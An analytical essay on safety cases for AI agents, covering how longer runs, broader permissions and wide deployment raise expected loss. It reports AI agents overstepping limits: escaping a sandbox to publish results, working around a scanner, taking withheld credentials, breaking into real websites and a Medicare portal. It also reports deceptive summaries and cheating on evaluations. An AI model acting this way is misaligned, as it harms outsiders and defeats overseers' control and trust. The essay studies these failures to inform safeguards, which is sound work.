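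The argument shows that good alignment is necessary, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence that a model is aligned. Wider access tends to weaken that evidence because it puts the model in settings where nobody has tested it. A developer who grants a new permission because of a model's good record is relying on how the model behaved without that permission. If the safety case is to rely more on alignment, the developer needs new evidence from the new setting, which it can collect by widening access in small steps while the old limits remain in place.

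## How longer unsupervised work changes the risk

Developers often widen a model's access by letting it work longer before anyone looks at the result. People call this giving the model more autonomy, but they use "autonomy" for three different things: the length of the task, the number of actions between human checks, and the model's freedom to choose its methods.

Longer tasks raise p, the chance of a harmful failure per task, because every further action is another chance for something to go wrong. The spacing of the checks mainly affects m, the share of failures that somebody stops in time, but also how much damage can build up before anyone steps in. The agent's freedom to choose its methods affects how well anyone can estimate p. Evaluators can test most of the ways an agent might edit one named file, but they can't list all the ways it might respond to an instruction to get the new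 release out by morning.

How long an agent works and how much it decides for itself can vary separately. Making the same edit to ten thousand files is a long job that leaves the agent little to decide, while settling a customer's complaint however it sees fit may take only ten actions. Much of this depends on how a company sets up the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as the combined result of how the model behaves, how the user supervises it and how the software is designed. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposes assessing autonomy by reading the code that runs an agent and scoring it for impact and oversight. An outsider could use this method to check some of the limits in a safety case without running the model.

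### How small failure rates add up

Suppose that each action has a probability q of being a harmful failure, whatever happened earlier in the run. The probability of at least one such failure in k actions is then

p = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

The table gives the results when q is one in 100,000.

| Actions in the task | Chance of at least one harmful failure |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05% |
| 500 | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 4.9% |
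| 50,000 | 39% |

This agent goes wrong in one out of 2,000 tasks that take 50 actions, and in about one out of 20 tasks that take 5,000 actions. A developer who ran the short task a few hundred times would probably see no failures.

A long task is riskier than many short ones when it is reviewed less often, because the agent can take more actions after a failure before anyone checks its work. One task of 5,000 actions and a hundred tasks of 50 actions have the same 4.9 per cent chance of at least one failure. If an engineer reviews the work after every short task, the agent takes about 25 more actions, on average, between a failure and the next review. In the long task, with one review at the end, it takes about 2,500.

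The same arithmetic shows how much testing a claim about long runs needs. By the rule of three, a developer needs 300,000 clean actions to show with 95 per cent confidence that q is no higher than one in 100,000. These could come from 6,000 short tasks or 60 long runs, but the short tasks support a claim about long runs only if the 4,000th action is no more dangerous than the 40th.

The 4.9 per cent figure for 5,000 actions assumes that steps are independent. In real runs they are not, and the risk can be lower or higher. A model can detect and undo its own mistakes. If it catches nine errors out of ten before they do harm, the figure falls to about 0.5 per cent. A model can also build on an early error. Suppose a coding agent misidentifies which of two databases is the test copy, and this raises its failure rate to one in 1,000 actions. If it continues for 5,000 actions without detecting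 the error, a harmful failure is almost certain. Claude Mythos 5 did something similar in the break-ins described above, when it kept acting on the mistaken assumption that the internet was a simulation.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some evidence on how strongly the steps of a run are correlated. It reports that a GPT-5 agent, run several times on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR was measuring success, and most failures to finish a task harm nobody. But if harmful failures cluster in the same way, an average of 4.9 per cent could consist of many tasks that are almost safe and a few that nearly always go wrong. The formula is therefore best used to show how low q has to be, not to predict how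 often a particular long run will fail.

### What short tests leave out

An agent works from a growing record of its instructions, the files it has read, tool output and its own notes. In a long run, it may need to follow an instruction from the first minute after thousands of lines have been added to that record. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. A test that ends after fifty actions is therefore less likely to reveal this problem.

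Long tasks also contain more obstacles, such as a missing password or a blocked download, where the agent must either stop or look for another way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents working alone completed an estimated 35 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent in March 2026. In many of the other 65 per cent, the agent presumably met an obstacle it couldn't overcome by permitted means. The agent's response to such obstacles is what matters for a safety case, and it can't be observed in a short test that the model easily passes.

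The third difference is that the person who started the work is away. During an hour-long session, the engineer is usually nearby and may notice that a service has gone down. An agent that deletes the wrong files at midnight can spend several more hours building on the mistake.

### The measured length of tasks

METR's 50 per cent time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can handle, but it is easy to misread as the length of time the model can safely run. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's results. The horizon is the human working time at which the fitted success rate is 50 per cent. The model usually finishes several times faster than the people do.

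GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above that length were unreliable with its current tasks.

Estimating a model's time horizon requires hard tasks that it fails as well as easier ones that it completes, and METR was running out of hard ones. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The longest tasks are also the least well calibrated. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. Nor does each tenfold increase in time horizon represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On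 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and reported that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

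A safety case needs reliability far above 50 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR doesn't report a horizon at 99 per cent, because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 per cent bar doesn't measure reliable performance. He is right about how people use METR's chart, though METR never offered it as a measure of safety.

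Agents do even worse on real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that they reach 80 per cent success on tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with about 4 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's benchmark. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. These results are a good reason to doubt forecasts that agents will soon do months of work alone. They are less reassuring about risk, because people can still start long runs despite a low success rate, as Anthropic did in the exercises that led to the four break-ins.

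### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how long agents run, based on millions of interactions between late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, its coding agent, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models alone do not explain it and that users were also learning to trust the tool with more.

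Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

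That may be true, but the reasons for interrupting only partly support it. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). These users were mostly trying to get the work done, which doesn't show that they would notice a harmful action in the middle of a long run. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder work.

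Complex tasks had less human supervision than simple ones. Among customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models, 87 per cent of tool calls (single uses of a tool by the model) on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones. Claude classified the calls, and a manual check found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. Claude Code partly makes up for the reduced supervision by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it. A safety case can count this as a safeguard only with evidence that the model stops at the right moments, which the study didn't measure.

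### OpenAI's long-horizon model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited internal use of it under monitoring. When earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they worked in, they had usually stopped and gone back to the user, but this one often kept trying.

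In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit on the public site GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after about an hour the model found a weakness in it and published the result. The disclosure did little harm, but it could not be undone. Although OpenAI quickly closed the submission, other contestants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7.

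In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the software that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model worked around the scanner, openly saying so to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI had designed its safeguards on the assumption that checking each action would be enough, but a series of steps that each looked acceptable could lead to something nobody would have approved.

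OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new evaluations based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. It also gave users a better view of what the model was doing. When researchers replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

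The existing evaluations had missed these failures, and OpenAI concludes that tests should match the length of real runs. But the episode doesn't show that running time alone caused them. The model was also more persistent than older ones, and so would try a wider range of means. It needed only an hour to get out of the sandbox, so a one-hour limit like the one in our coding agent's safety case might barely have prevented the escape. An older model left running for a week might have given up on the first evening.

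OpenAI reports no failure rate from before or after the pause. The replays tested the new monitor on failures that OpenAI already knew about, so they provide little evidence about new kinds. The severity ratings also seem to depend partly on luck. In one case rated low-severity, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The improvement is still evidence for a safety case, because training the model to remember its instructions kept it aligned through longer runs.

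### GPT-6.1 Astra and scope authorization

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company had built the model to do demanding work from start to finish with little human interaction. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because of its own test results.

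Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra was worse in two areas than GPT-6 Astra, released less than a month before. It was more deceptive, in that it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It went ahead without asking for permission, and at times used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. But it had improved on "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. An agent has to get past some difficulties on its own to be useful for long work, but if it never stops, it will eventually exceed a limit that was intended.

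OpenAI found the faults in testing, before any customer had the model, which counts against the idea that only real use can reveal them. The case also shows how quickly evidence about one version can go out of date. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. A safety case that carried this finding over to the next version would have been wrong within weeks.

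The results for GPT-6 Astra depended on who tested it and how. AISI ran simulated cybersecurity exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorized attack on a software supplier in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Completing such an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so the increase can't be attributed to disposition alone. The model may also have recognised the simulation. But AISI also found that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

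The press accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra give neither failure rates nor the length of the test tasks, so readers can't tell from them whether its faults get worse over longer runs. Astra was not the model in a separate incident on 20 September, in which an OpenAI agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. OpenAI said it would look for the cause of Astra's regression and keep training the same base model. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November.

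Deception is probably the more damaging of the two faults for a case for long unsupervised work. Nobody reads 5,000 actions at the end of a run, so the reviewer reads the agent's summary and looks up whatever seems odd. If the summary leaves out the actions the reviewer would have objected to, the scheduled review won't catch them.

### Limits that a safety case can set

A safety case can set a maximum run length, which should be measured in actions as well as hours. Anthropic offers a mode in which Claude Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times faster, so switching to it could allow up to 2.5 times as many actions under a limit set only in hours. The maximum should be no longer than the runs in the tests. Sessions that continue one another through shared notes must count as one run, or an agent could work for a week in one-hour sessions. A developer may be unable to verify that outside customers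 keep to the limit. Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests from its customers' software into a single session, so it doesn't know how long their agents run.

The developer can use the failure rate to set the number of actions between checks. If there is good evidence that q is below one in 100,000 for runs of this kind, and the safety case allows a 0.5 per cent chance of a harmful failure between checks, the agent may take about 500 actions before someone has to check its work. The developer should also define in the safety case what counts as a check. In light of GPT-6.1 Astra, reading only the agent's own report shouldn't count, and spending ten minutes reviewing a night's work barely counts.

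Requiring approval for every action would not be safer in practice. At ten seconds each, 5,000 approvals would take almost 14 hours, and few people would keep reading the requests for that long. Anthropic argues against such rules and wants people to be able to intervene when it matters. A safety case can still require approval for a short list of actions, such as publishing anything, deleting data, using a new credential or contacting an outside system. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8 per cent of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 5,000 actions would need about 40 approvals.

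A list that covers actions individually won't catch a harmful sequence of permitted ones, so OpenAI added a monitor for the whole run. The software around the agent also has to enforce the list, because an approval rule that leaves it to the model to ask is only as reliable as the model's disposition to do so. AISI has seen a model identify an action as out of scope and take it anyway.

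## How tools and permissions change the worst outcome

An approval rule restricts when an agent may use its access, but a company can also restrict what the agent has access to. That decision largely determines s, the average loss from a failure that nothing stops, and limits how bad the worst failure can be. Researchers use the term "affordances" for the things a system can do in its setting because of its tools, permissions, credentials or network connection. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 defines sabotage as something done by a model "with access to powerful affordances".

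### One model in five settings

The effect is easiest to see if the model stays the same and only its setting changes.

A model that can only write text does harm through the people who read it. It may tell a patient the wrong dose or help a criminal commit fraud. Someone who gets a wrong answer has a chance to check it before acting on it, and usually bears the loss, but the fraud victims have no such chance. Text alone can even lead to a catastrophe if it helps somebody build a weapon, so text-only access carries the lowest risk only for harm that the model does by its own actions.

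A model with read access to files can also disclose what it finds. Nobody can undo a disclosure, so read access is less safe than it looks, even though it leaves the files unchanged. A company can replace a leaked password in minutes, but a customer whose medical history leaks has no similar remedy and probably never knew that an agent was reading it.

A model that can run code can change or delete things and use up computing time. On an isolated machine that holds only copies, the owner can restore everything from the originals. On a shared machine, colleagues may lose work too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a researcher who asked an early version of the model to end one evaluation. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model shut down all similar evaluations on the server, including other people's. Staff could run them again, but they were expensive.

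Network access exposes people with no connection to the company to harm. The agent can now email a stranger, publish a file or attack somebody's server, and it can't undo any of these actions. An early version of Mythos Preview publicly posted an employee's code-related work, which the employee had not wanted made public. Deleting such a page stops new readers but doesn't remove copies that others have already made.

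Credentials, payment tools and access to live systems let the agent act with the company's authority. A bank that receives a payment order with valid credentials has little reason to question it. Banks can sometimes recover a payment, and engineers can restore a deleted database if they have a recent backup, but no one can undo the disruption to customers while the service was down.

These steps aren't always in order of danger. An agent that can't run code but can use a company credit card may do more damage than one that can run any code on an isolated machine.

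Suppose the model does a million tasks in each setting, fails harmfully in one out of every 10,000, and nothing stops the failures. That makes 100 harmful failures per setting. The average losses below are invented, but differences of this size are plausible.

| Setting | Average loss per failure | Expected loss over a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | $10 | $1,000 |
| Read access to files | $100 | $10,000 |
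| Code on an isolated machine | $500 | $50,000 |
| Open network access | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Credentials, payments and live systems | $200,000 | $20 million |

The expected loss grows 20,000-fold even though p stays the same. To offset that through better alignment alone, a developer would have to reduce the failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 200 million. By the rule of three, it would then need 600 million tests without a failure to show that it had succeeded.

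In practice p would also change, because every new tool adds a way to fail. Developers can lower p for particular tools. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorized transactions, lose data or take excessive access in realistic browsing and office settings. That is useful evidence for deciding whether to give Astra a payment tool, but it doesn't limit how much a single bad payment could cost.

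The averages in the table also don't show the worst case. An average loss of about $200,000 could come from 99 failures that cost $10,000 each and one that costs $19 million. A sample of tests may well miss the $19 million failure, but the company can work out much of the worst case in advance by listing what the agent can reach. For example, an agent whose only access to money is a prepaid card with $500 on it can't spend more than that, regardless of its character.

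### Permissions that are dangerous together

Working out what an agent can do is harder than listing its permissions, because permissions combine. Suppose one agent can read a private customer file but can't send anything out, and another can use the web but has no access to private data. Neither can leak the file, but an agent with both permissions can, and hidden instructions in a web page may be enough to make it do so. A reviewer who considered each permission separately could reasonably have approved both.

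A safety case therefore has to assess sets of permissions. The company only has to examine the set it grants, rather than each of the more than 1,000 sets that ten permissions can form. It starts with the granted permissions and adds everything they make reachable. It then adds whatever the new items make reachable, and repeats this until a round adds nothing.

For example, the company may allow its coding agent to download software packages from the internet. The agent's copy of the code contains an old password for a storage account that holds nightly backups of the customer database, and the agent can reach that account over the internet. It can therefore copy the customer database, although the company only decided to let it read code and download packages.

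Early versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview obtained credentials for messaging services and source control that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, because other programs on the same machine held them. In another case, a tool that Anthropic intended only for editing files let the model run any code. Both times, the permission allowed more than its name implied. Permission to manage access controls potentially includes all other permissions, and Anthropic did not give it to Mythos Preview.

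What an agent can reach also depends on its capability. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with hardened defences and no planted way in. The models had to take control of the company's research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that, with the same task and network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

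We can infer little from this result about well-defended companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's caveats that the network was small, nobody was defending it, and some of the usual Windows protections were off. But the result does show that a company can't reuse its list of what an agent can reach when the model version changes. What an agent can reach also depends on how long it runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so a limit of an hour or two would probably have kept the research systems out of its reach as well.

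### The Mythos Preview paradox

In April 2026 Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model on essentially every dimension it could measure, but also judged that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may still put clients in greater danger, because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and those guides can take them to more dangerous places.

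Anthropic gives three reasons. A more capable model does more damage when it acts on a bad intention or a misunderstanding, which raises s. It often chooses methods that an ordinary user finds hard to follow, which lowers m, the share of failures that somebody stops. And because it works well alone, people give it more access and watch it less, which raises s and lowers m.

Suppose p falls to a tenth of its old value, the average loss triples, and the share of failures that nobody stops rises from 10 to 40 per cent. The expected loss per task then rises to 0.1 × 3 × 4 = 1.2 times its old value. If the average loss only doubles, the result is 0.8, and the better-aligned model is safer. Anthropic publishes no figures for these changes, so readers can't check the conclusion by calculation.

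All the severe incidents involved early versions of Mythos Preview, which according to Anthropic were already less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. Staff used the model broadly, often giving it more access and interacting with it less than they had with earlier models. This fits the comparison with the guide, which predicts fewer failures with worse results. But nobody gave Opus 4.6 the same work with the same access, so we don't know whether it would have done less damage or more. A proper test would be to run both models on the same tasks, first with the old permissions and then with the new ones.

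AISI also measured how often models cheated unprompted in its cybersecurity evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8 per cent, compared with 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks that training methods matter a great deal. The ranking supports Anthropic's premise that Mythos Preview behaves comparatively well, and the lack of a clear link counts against a simpler explanation of the paradox, that capable models just misbehave more. However, cheating in an evaluation is only a rough proxy for reckless action elsewhere, and 7.8 per cent is not a low rate for an agent with live credentials.

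Clients who hire an experienced guide for an easy climb are safer than they would be with a novice. A developer could likewise keep its better-aligned model on the old work with the old permissions. This would remove the third of Anthropic's reasons but not the first, because a more capable model can reach further from the same permissions, as the two Astras did in Zero Energy. The developer would also give up much of the benefit for which it built the model.

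Anthropic's two risk assessments show how much of this the developer chooses. The report on Opus 4.6 covered eight routes to catastrophe, two of them inside other organisations (rival AI developers and governments), and in it Anthropic admitted that it knew less about how outsiders used the model. The assessment of Mythos Preview covered only six, because few outsiders had access, yet Anthropic rated the overall risk higher than before. If that is right, the increase came from use inside the company, where Anthropic grants the permissions. The size of the increase is unclear, since the rating went from "very low but not negligible" to "very low, but higher than for previous models".

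On this evidence, Anthropic has described a real mechanism but has not shown how large its effect is. The mechanism is enough to rule out the common inference that a model with a better alignment record must be safe with more access.

### AISI's tests with safeguards off

Two AISI tests in 2026 looked at what agents do without the usual limits. In July, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

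The actions occurred in about 21 per cent of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 3 per cent of Sol's 35. These percentages are less precise than they look because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents picked up accounts and files that an earlier one had left online. The other five models took no such action in a total of 44 runs. That is about nine runs each, and nine runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of more than one in four.

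In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. Agents also went out of scope in other runs where they had what they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior. OpenAI (2026) adds that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but left out how they could use the open internet. AISI had accepted the risk of live internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

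In the second test, the simulation described in the previous section, GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

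OpenAI also tested whether models exceed their permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible, using what it learned from the July break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without production safeguards, Sol exceeded its scope in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none, the reverse of the order in AISI's test. AISI counted completed attacks, while OpenAI counted every case in which a model went beyond its permitted targets. OpenAI also built its test around a failure it knew about, which is the kind a developer is most likely to have fixed. Neither result gives Astra's general failure rate, and a safety case that cited only one of them would mislead its readers.

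Tests run without safeguards are good evidence of what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls such results a lower bound, because a system that has completed a task can do at least that much, although it's unclear how well the ability carries over to another context. The tests also show that a model's disposition will not reliably hold it back if its other limits fail.

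The test results don't give the rate of harm in a released product, which also depends on how often the situation comes up in real use and how many attempts the safeguards miss. If the situation arose once in 100,000 tasks and the safeguards stopped 99 attempts out of 100, a rate of 29.2 per cent in the test would become about three unblocked attacks in 100 million tasks. Both assumptions are invented, and the second may be too generous, because Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when researchers told it to.

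The test may also have made Astra look worse than it would be under supervision. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval. A person would presumably have refused, but during a long overnight run the agent may get no better answer than it got in the test. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results.

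Some real deployments have safeguards turned off. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to vetted partners for defensive security work and chose not to block requests that triggered its misuse detectors, because blocking them would have interfered with that work. This deployment resembles AISI's conditions more closely than a public chatbot does. A safety case should state which safeguards are on for which users, and count only those.

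### The Medicare portal

In September 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Help Net Security, the agent accessed both public and non-public files. His confirmation does not establish how sensitive the non-public files were, and a statistics portal may hold no data about individual patients.

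The Australian government had not let the agent in and had no say over its tools or network access. If s included only the losses of the developer and its customers, this break-in would barely increase it. Economists call harm to outsiders an externality, and people tend to spend too little on preventing harm they don't bear. The safety case should therefore state whose losses it counts, and include anyone the agent can reach. An agent on the open internet can reach too many organisations for the developer to describe their systems, let alone warn them.

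This kind of harm is also irreversible. The portal's operators can close the gap, but they can't undo the reading of a file. They also have to find out where any copies went, which depends partly on the developer's records.

### Putting a ceiling on the loss

A safety case can bound s most directly by listing the agent's permissions and having the software around the agent block everything else. Each entry should state the permission's purpose, everything the agent can reach by combining it with the others, and an expiry date. Narrow entries are much easier to defend than broad ones. The agents in AISI's July test needed to download tools, which calls for a connection to a few known sites or to a local store of approved software. AISI now requires its staff to actively justify internet access and is building finer network controls into its simulated networks.

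Limits on spending and data access cap the worst possible loss only if they apply to the total as well as to each action. An agent that may spend up to $50 at a time, with no daily limit, could spend $250,000 in 5,000 actions. Similarly, a limit of 100 customer records per query protects very little if the agent can make a thousand queries. The developer should set each total at an amount it could tolerate losing if the agent misused all of it.

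Some harms become minor if the company makes them reversible. It can keep deleted files in a holding area for 30 days and hold payments for a day before they leave the account. The agent must not have permission to empty the holding area or alter the backups, and engineers should practise restoring from them. Somebody must also notice the error in time, because a 30-day backup doesn't help with an error discovered on day 31. The company cannot reverse disclosures or messages to outsiders, so permission to make or send them needs the tightest limits.

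All of this assumes that the real environment matches the one in the safety case, and in 2026 it repeatedly did not. The break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations are one example. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a company that tests its models, had run exercises in an environment that was supposed to be offline but had an internet connection. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into that website. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data. Even in Zero Energy, which AISI ran offline after tightening its rules, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI's researchers had intended.

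Before each run, the developer should test the environment from where the agent will operate, using the agent's own account. Software can try to reach an outside address, open a file that should be inaccessible and list every credential it can see. The instructions in Irregular's exercises told the models that they had no internet access, and a single attempted connection would probably have shown that this was false. These tests find only the routes that somebody thought to try, so the developer of a very capable model also needs skilled people to look for others. The developer has to repeat this work whenever the network or the model version changes.

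## How wide deployment multiplies rare failures

A list of permissions shows what one copy of an agent can reach, but the developer of a popular model runs many copies at once. It runs them for customers it has never met, some of whom connect the model to tools the developer has never seen. This breadth most obviously increases N, the number of tasks in the formula for expected loss, but it changes the other factors too.

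Suppose the software company from the earlier sections starts selling its coding agent. The expected loss rises in proportion to the number of tasks. Running more copies at once shortens the time between failures, so a thousand may happen before engineers hear of the first. A wider variety of users and settings makes p harder to estimate, because tests on the company's own code are weak evidence of how the agent will perform on a hospital's billing software. Some customers will also build products on the agent with their own instructions and tools, which can change p and s without the company's knowledge.

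The number of tasks and the variety of settings can grow separately. A translation service may run a million documents a day through a model in exactly the same way, while a trial with fifty firms may involve only a few hundred tasks but fifty different settings.

### One failure in a million tasks

If a system performs a million tasks, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful failure, the expected number of failures is one. This is true whether or not the failures are independent, because expected values add.

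If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. The chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. A company that can repair a few damaged databases a day can plan for failures on this scale.

Now suppose the copies fail only when one shared trigger appears. The trigger has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing during the batch, and it makes every copy fail. Each task still has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, but the company will almost certainly see no failures, and if it sees any, it will see a million at once. The table adds a case in between, where the copies run in a thousand groups, each with its own trigger.

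| How the failures are related | Chance of at least one | Average number when there are any | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 1.6 | 1 |
| Groups of 1,000 fail together | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 |
| All copies fail together | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 | 1 |

The variance, which measures how far the number of failures tends to stray from its average, does show the difference:

variance = N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

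Here ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two tasks, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The variance is about one in the first row of the table and about a million in the last. Even a correlation of 0.001, which would be hard to detect in tests, makes the variance about a thousand times as large as it would be if failures were independent.

A company that runs one such batch a day has about a 0.04 per cent chance of meeting the shared trigger within a year. If a million simultaneous failures would be a catastrophe, this chance is about 3,650 times the ceiling of one in ten million a year that Buhl and colleagues use for illustration. If failures were independent, the company would have the same expected number of them, but they would occur roughly once a day and cause no catastrophe.

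The company probably won't discover the problem through experience either. After a thousand batches it has completed a billion tasks, and there is a 99.9% chance that it has seen no failures. Those tasks amount to only a thousand independent tests, one for each batch. If the company treated them as a billion independent tests, the 3/n bound would put the failure rate below three in a billion, when it is really one in a million.

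A million failures in one afternoon can also do more than a million times as much harm as one. When one pharmacy's ordering system breaks down, its customers can go to another pharmacy, but not if every pharmacy in town uses the same agent and all their systems fail together.

### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of a model are more likely to make the same mistakes than programmers given the same instructions, because the copies have the same weights, and often the same software and nearly the same instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of how alike they act. When 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In several runs of a writing workshop, agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody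 had suggested a subject.

Choosing the same story title is harmless, but agents can just as easily make the same bad decision. In another experiment, agents had to submit jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that polled the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. An agent that had the queue to itself could have done the same without much harm.

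Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. The true correlation therefore probably lies between the first and last rows of the table. Anthropic's examples don't show where in that range it falls for harmful failures.

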